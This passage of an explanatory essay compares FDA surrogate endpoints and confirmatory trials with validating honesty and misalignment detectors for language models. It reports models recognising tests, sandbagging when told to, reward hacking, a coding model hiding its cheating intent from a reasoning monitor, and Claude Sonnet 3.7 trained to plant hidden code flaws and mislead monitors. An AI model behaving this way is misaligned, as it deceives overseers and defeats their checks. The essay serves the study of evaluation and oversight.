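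Many existing tests are easy to recognize. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained a probe to tell test prompts from real ones using the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. It reached an AUROC of 0.82 on held-out data, compared with 0.58 for a classifier based on prompt length. They then applied the probe to four sets of deception tests. It classed 100 percent of the insider trading prompts as test-like, along with 94 percent of the prompts about deliberate underperformance, 81 percent of the role-playing prompts, and 37 percent of the prompts in a set of short, realistic situations.

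Those figures show that the model represents something that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but not that it acts on the difference. The probe may partly be detecting style. It also gave test-like readings for real users' maths questions that resembled benchmark problems.

Nguyen and colleagues came closer to a causal test with questions about hazardous knowledge. Llama answered 58.6 percent correctly, but only 15.6 percent when told to underperform. Adding a sentence about being deployed to the prompt restored 83 percent of the lost accuracy, bringing it to about 51 percent. Changing the activations along the direction the probe used to recognize tests restored less than 5 percent of the loss. Suppressing activity along that direction to study a model's natural behaviour may therefore leave the behaviour unchanged. However, the researchers had told Llama to underperform, and a model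 that had learned to behave well only during tests might respond differently.

The drop in covert actions after anti-scheming training is good evidence about behaviour in the test scenarios. It is uncertain whether test behaviour still relates to deployment behaviour in the same way, and the rise in recognition of tests is a reason to doubt that it does. Medicine has no close equivalent to this problem, since a patient's arteries can't detect whether a trial is under way.

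### Safer in conversation than in action

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the intended task, for example by tampering with the tests that check a program. In a 2025 study, Anthropic found that models that learned to do this could also become misaligned in other ways. Safety training on ordinary chat conversations then improved the models' behaviour more on chat tests than on agentic tests, in which a model uses tools and carries out tasks.

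Here the proxy was the chat result, and the true outcome was safe behaviour wherever people use the model. The agentic tests, a separate measure, showed that the chat result overstated the improvement. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* likewise describes misbehaviour that is learned through reward hacking and can survive later safety training.

The gap between chat and agentic results depends on how similar the two sets of tests are. If the agentic tasks are harder, or if the model started with more failures in chat, chat results can improve more. A fairer comparison would use the same harmful goal in both, for example by asking a model to describe a fraud in one test and giving it the tools to commit that fraud in the other.

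Averaging chat and agentic results can hide unsafe behavior in agentic tasks. Suppose a test suite has 900 chat prompts and 100 agentic tasks, and a model behaves unsafely in 20 percent of each. If training reduces this to 2 percent in chat and 15 percent in agentic tasks, the overall rate falls from 20 to 3.3 percent. But if half of the model's real work is agentic, its unsafe rate in deployment is 8.5 percent. Reweighting the results to match real use corrects the rate but doesn't account for severity, and an unsafe action by a model with access to a company's systems may do far more damage than an unsafe sentence in chat.

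Evidence from other models also suggests that safe conversation doesn't ensure safe action. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested 19 open-weight models on ToolEmu, a benchmark in which models carry out tasks with simulated tools, and every model scored poorly on safety. Earlier studies, mostly of chat, had typically found that models start out safe and that further training weakens their safeguards. When the researchers trained models specifically for agentic safety, the improvement lasted through later training for helpfulness. But neither order of training produced models that were both safe and helpful, although the training data contained strategies that were both.

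## Held-out measures and confirmation after adoption

Developers often have to decide whether to rely on a safety score before anyone has validated it. Drug regulators face a similar decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a formal procedure for approving some drugs because they improve an unproven surrogate, on condition that the manufacturer then tests whether patients benefit.

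### Approval on an unproven surrogate

The FDA can grant a drug ordinary approval based on a validated surrogate. If the surrogate is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, the FDA can grant accelerated approval, which it introduced in 1992 in response to HIV/AIDS and reserves for serious diseases. The manufacturer must then complete a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if it doesn't (Federation of American Scientists, *Confirming Hope*). The FDA credits this route with giving patients new cancer drugs a median of 3.1 years sooner, according to IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026*.

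The FDA accepts a surrogate only for a stated context of use, which specifies how a company will use the biomarker, in which patients and for what purpose. Its drug approvals are also specific to a use. Attobrah (2026), in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*, reports that on September 30, 2026 the agency withdrew Zepzelca's accelerated approval for patients whose cancer had grown during or after platinum chemotherapy, because a confirmatory trial had not shown longer survival. The drug is still approved as maintenance treatment in combination with another drug.

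For an honesty score, a context of use would name the kind of conversation as well as the starting model and training method.

Even surrogates that the FDA calls validated may have little evidence behind them. The Federation cites a review of 15 FDA validation studies of surrogates for cancer drugs. Only one of the studies found a strong correlation with survival. The agency's public table lists more than 200 surrogates without giving the strength of the evidence for each, and companies designing new trials treat a listing as a sign of acceptance.

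In 2021, the FDA gave accelerated approval to the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it reduced amyloid in the brain, although the agency's statisticians had found no association between changes in amyloid and patients' clinical outcomes. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then restricted coverage to patients in randomized trials that measured those outcomes. A developer could likewise release a model first to users who have agreed to let reviewers check its answers.

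### How many approvals hold up

The FDA's drug centre had granted 333 accelerated approvals by June 30, 2025, according to its *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025). IntuitionLabs collects several studies of what happened to such approvals. The studies count approvals differently, so their totals don't match the FDA's.

| Approvals studied | Converted to full approval | Withdrawn | Undecided |
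|---|---|---|---|
| 344 for all diseases, 1992 to 2024 | 189 (55%) | 45 (13%) | 110 (32%) |
| 46 for cancer, 2013 to 2017, followed for at least five years | 29 (63%) | 10 (22%) | 7 (15%) |
| 138 for cancer with a completed assessment, 1992 to January 2025 | 77.5% | 22.5% | None |

In the largest group, 81 percent of the decided approvals converted. This doesn't show that the surrogates were right 81 percent of the time, because undecided cases may include a larger share of disappointing drugs, and some confirmatory trials measure another surrogate, such as time until the cancer grows, instead of survival. The withdrawal rate also depends on how strictly the FDA acts. Of the 23 cancer approvals withdrawn by April 2023, 17 were withdrawn in the previous three years.

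Confirmation is slow and sometimes reveals harm. Half of the conversions in the 2013 to 2017 group took more than 6.3 years. Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma, received accelerated approval in February 2021 and lost it three years later, after its confirmatory trial showed increased mortality. Andexxa, which reverses the effect of blood thinners, was on the market for more than seven years. In its confirmatory trial, 14.6 percent of patients given the drug developed blood clots, compared with 6.9 percent of those given usual care.

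Many patients can take a drug before such a trial produces results. RAPS's *Study: Certain cancer drugs saw widespread use before accelerated approval withdrawal* describes three cancer drugs that lost approvals because of negative trials. While those approvals were in force, more than a quarter of patients with the relevant cancers received one of the drugs instead of standard care.

### The powers added in 2022

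Manufacturers could once obtain accelerated approval with little more than a promise to run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA had limited means of forcing them to finish it. A manufacturer that already sells the drug also has little to gain from an unfavourable result. AgencyIQ's *FDA's new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process* reports that Congress responded in late 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be underway before approval, or within a set time afterwards. The law also lets it withdraw approval faster if the manufacturer doesn't pursue the trial diligently.

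The FDA has issued draft guidance on how it intends to use these powers. RAPS's *Accelerated approval* reports that the agency will set conditions for the confirmatory trial by the date of approval, possibly including enrolment targets and milestones, and won't consider accelerated approval if an adequate trial isn't feasible. According to Gibson Dunn's *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials Be Underway Prior to Accelerated Approval* (2025), the agency "generally intends" to require that the trial be underway before approval. According to Sava (2025), a trial counts as underway when it has a target completion date, has demonstrated progress and has started enrolment. The drafts don't bind the agency, but the 2022 law gives it the power to impose such conditions.

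Setting a condition doesn't ensure that anyone meets it. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) describes Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases that the FDA approved in 2021 while ordering a further safety study. By autumn 2025 the study had enrolled 21 of its planned 300 patients. It was supposed to measure liver damage, among other risks, and the agency had meanwhile identified dozens of cases of liver damage possibly or probably linked to the drug. Confirmatory trials of benefit can fall behind in the same way as this safety study.

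### Training on a detector or holding it back

A confirmatory trial is informative because it measures something other than the surrogate used for approval. A developer that trains on its best misbehaviour detector may have no independent measure left. Matt MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025) argues that developers should keep the detector for testing finished models.

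MacDermott imagines a developer with a long list of training ideas, only 10 percent of which produce an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as its developer intends. The developer has a test that passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones. But any misaligned model that fails the test would pass after a small change to its parameters.

If the developer penalizes the model during training for failing the test, MacDermott expects the final model to pass but have only a 10 percent chance of being aligned, because training will probably make the small change a misaligned model needs to pass. If the developer instead trains without the test, discards any model that fails and tries another idea, the first model to pass has a 50 percent chance of being aligned.

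His analogy is a search for someone who speaks French. Asking strangers to translate a sentence works fairly well, but putting up a poster that offers £1 million for the translation does not, because people who speak no French will look it up.

The calculation uses Bayes' rule in its odds form:

odds of alignment after passing = odds before the test × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned).

In MacDermott's example, the odds before the test are 1 to 9 and the ratio of pass rates is 9, so a passing model has even odds. If the odds start even, a pass raises them to 9 to 1.

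One commenter replied that training on the test could also improve the odds before the test, by making more of the models aligned. Training on the test is then better only if this gain outweighs the loss of information from the test. Suppose the held-out test would raise even odds to 9 to 1. The table shows how good the training method must become to match that result, depending on how much training weakens the test.

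| Aligned models that pass after training | Misaligned models that pass after training | Odds needed before the test | Share aligned before the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 90% | 45% | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| 100% | 100% | 9 to 1 | 90% |

If every model passes the test after training on it, passing is no longer evidence of alignment. Training on the test is then better than holding it out only if it raises the starting odds of alignment above 9 to 1. In MacDermott's own example, where only 10 percent of models start out aligned, training on the test would have to raise that share above 50 percent.

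The formula doesn't determine which strategy is better, because it doesn't specify how much training changes the starting odds. MacDermott derives the 50 percent from his assumptions but bases the 10 percent on intuition, since nobody can be sure what path training will take. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, training with a strong detector reduced lying and training with a weak one greatly increased it, so training could raise or lower the share of good models.

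Holding the test back also costs more. In MacDermott's example, only 18 percent of models pass, so the developer would need five or six complete training runs on average to get one that passes. That may be affordable for a small model but not for one of the largest. The method also depends on having some alignment ideas that work. If only 1 percent of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, MacDermott calculates that a passing model has a 2 percent chance of being aligned.

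### The 2026 dispute over interpretability

In early 2026 this argument expanded to include interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), by the company's chief scientist Tom McGrath, proposes using interpretability to control what a model learns from each example. In his illustration, a model trains on mathematics problems with solutions written in pirate slang. Ordinary training teaches it both. Interpretability tools could separate the two parts of the training update, letting the developer keep only the mathematics.

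McGrath acknowledges that crude versions of this fail. If a developer blocks the internal direction that represents pirate slang, the model learns another way to represent it, because the examples still reward the slang. He therefore looks for methods that don't work against what the training data reward.

Critics call training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique", a phrase from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) quotes an earlier version of the objection, made by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." A developer who penalizes visible bad reasoning may reduce it or merely hide it, and the detector's output doesn't show which happened. In *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a critic extends the objection to McGrath's method, arguing that unless the developer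 can interpret every part of an update, optimization pressure will move into the parts the developer doesn't understand.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defended the research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He argues that all training optimizes some proxy for good behaviour, and that whether a model's internals are a worse proxy than its answers is an empirical question. Internals might also reveal things that answers don't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it was being watched. He doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet for losing it as a test to matter much.

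Bronson Schoen replied that the important thing is to have a detector that training hasn't touched. A developer who trains on a model's answers can still check its written reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check the internals. After training on the internals, the developer has no deeper level to check. Nanda answered that internals offer more than one measure. If simple probes stop working, more complex probes or probes for other concepts may still work.

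Nanda is more worried about repeatedly refitting a probe during training, which he expects would eventually leave a model that no probe can read. The experiments from ETH Zurich and Tübingen are some evidence against this, because new linear probes still worked after training with refitted ones. But those runs may have been too short to show the effect he fears.

McGrath and his critic partly agree. McGrath proposes training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. Training tools must use little compute because they run constantly, while a final test can be slow and thorough. He accepts that tools built on the same assumptions may share weaknesses. In an exchange on *themanxloiner's shortform*, he wrote that he would endorse such methods for a risky run, such as training a leading model, only with a strong solution to this problem. His critic agreed that separate tools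 might help and supported research into how much they do, but did not think a company with Goodfire's commercial interests was the best one to do that research.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes two experiments that show why the choice of tools matters. OpenAI penalized a coding model when a monitor found evidence of cheating in its written reasoning, and the model learned to cheat without revealing its intention. The monitor could read the reasoning but not the model's actions, so the model could easily avoid the penalty by hiding its intention. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden flaws into code while evading monitors. With one monitor, the model used its reasoning either to design subtler flaws or to persuade the monitor that they were harmless. When separate monitors checked the code and the reasoning, the model could no longer benefit from its reasoning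 without being caught.

Anthropic's result supports training on several different measures, but a developer who trains on both monitors can't use either as an independent test. McGrath's split requires at least one further measure that fails in different cases. A developer can look for one by applying each candidate to known lies that the training measure misses. If the candidate misses most of the same lies, holding it out of training adds little as a check.

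### How adoption hides failure

Using a score to make decisions changes what a developer can learn about the score. Once Schultzberg's release rule takes effect, a company runs experiments on live users only when the score is inconclusive. If high scores stop leading to better outcomes, the remaining experiments can produce the same results as before, because none of them involves a high score.

Schultzberg's remedy is to run a full experiment anyway on a random share of the changes that the rule would have shipped. The company may also need to test some changes that the rule would have stopped. Random selection matters because a team that chose its own cases might pick those it was already confident about.

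An audit on this scale may still give a weak warning. Suppose a company makes 200 changes a year, and the rule would ship 28 of them. The company randomly selects seven of the 28 to test, and each experiment correctly shows whether the change helped. If the share of failures has risen from 5 to 30 percent, the company has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one failure. But it would also have a 30 percent chance of finding one if the share were still 5 percent. Waiting for two failures reduces the chance of a false alarm to 4 percent, but also reduces the chance of detecting the rise to 67 percent.

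A confirmatory trial tests one drug, and its success is limited evidence about the next drug approved on the same surrogate. A random audit checks a sample of decisions to test whether the decision rule still works, but leaves most decisions unchecked. The FDA requires confirmation after every accelerated approval, but generally not when a drug wins ordinary approval on a validated surrogate. If a validated surrogate became unreliable for a new class of drugs, there might be no trial to reveal it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes yearly reviews of listed surrogates, with public money for new studies. Further trials of some randomly chosen drugs with ordinary approval would supply evidence for those reviews.

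### What an audit of honesty could observe

A developer can audit an honesty detector by having careful reviewers check a random sample of the answers it passed, since reviewing only flagged answers would not show whether the detector is missing more deception than before. Suppose 10 percent of passed answers were deceptive when the developer validated the detector, and the developer wants to know if that share has doubled. A sample of 150 would contain about 15 deceptive answers at the old rate and 30 at the new one. If the developer treats 22 or more as a sign of doubling, the audit would catch a real doubling about 19 times in 20 and raise a false alarm about one time in 20 when the share hasn't changed.

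The best evidence would come from claims that reviewers can compare with a record. If a model says it ran a set of tests, reviewers can check the log. They can also check factual claims against sources and ask the model the same question in neutral terms to see whether its answer changes. They have much less evidence when a model gives a misleading reason for its advice or leaves out something that only it noticed.

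If reviewers miss some lies, the true rate of lying may be higher than their results suggest. If they find no lies in 3,000 randomly chosen conversations, the rate of lies they can recognize is probably below 0.1 percent. If they recognize 60 percent of lies, the total rate is probably below about 0.17 percent. But if they never recognize a certain kind of lie, no sample, however large, can show that it is rare. To help measure how many lies reviewers miss, researchers could add conversations in which they have planted lies, without telling the reviewers which ones.

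Auditing stored conversations has an advantage over the artificial tests discussed earlier. If the developer chooses the sample after the conversations end, a model can't tell during a conversation whether anyone will review it. But the developer needs users' permission to read their conversations, and those who agree may use the model differently from those who don't.

To learn whether a new model is more honest than the old one, the developer also needs a comparison group. It could keep a random share of users on the old model and have reviewers check responses from both models without knowing which model produced them. This would be the closest equivalent of a confirmatory trial. As with the FDA's 2022 powers, the check is more likely to happen if the developer starts it before the release and decides in advance what result would lead it to withdraw the model.

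### How repeated use wears out a held-out test

A developer can weaken a test without training on it. MacDermott's calculation assumes that after each failure the developer moves on to an unrelated idea. He acknowledges that in practice developers use earlier results to decide what to try next, and usually look for the highest score, not just a passing one. He argues that overfitting to a held-out test is possible but much less of a problem than overfitting to a training target.

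The size of the reduction depends on what the developer does after a failure. Suppose half of all training approaches produce aligned models and the rest never do. When a model fails, the developer keeps the approach, adjusts it, and tests the new model. Each model has a 90 percent chance of passing if it is aligned and a 10 percent chance if it is not.

| Attempts allowed per approach | Bad approaches that eventually pass | Passing approaches that are good |
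|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | 41% | 71% |
| 10 | 65% | 61% |
| 20 | 88% | 53% |

After 20 attempts the test is almost worthless, even though no model has trained on it. If the developer had switched to an unrelated approach after each failure, 90 percent of the passing models would still have been aligned, however many attempts it took. The test also loses its value if the approaches seem different but share a fault. Another commenter on MacDermott's post made this point, noting that alignment may be easy enough for many ideas to work or so hard that almost none do. A long run of failures is then evidence that the model that finally passes is misaligned.

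A developer should record every model it tested, including those it discarded, and report the number of attempts alongside the result. Replacing the test prompts helps if models passed by chance or if the developer had tuned them to the old prompts, but not if the detector consistently misses a certain kind of lie, because models that tell such lies will pass on the new prompts too.

A second detector helps more if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. If the odds start even, one test with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises them to 9 to 1, and a second independent test with the same ratio raises them to 81 to 1. Running the first test again on the same model might add almost nothing. MacDermott notes that several fairly good independent detectors could together be as useful as one very good one. For example, two independent detectors with a ratio of 3 each would match the ratio of 9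 in his original test.

The developer can also reserve one detector for a single use just before release, and keep its results from the people who design the training. If the model fails, telling them why may help them fix a serious fault. But once they use that information to change the training, the developer needs a different detector for the next final test.
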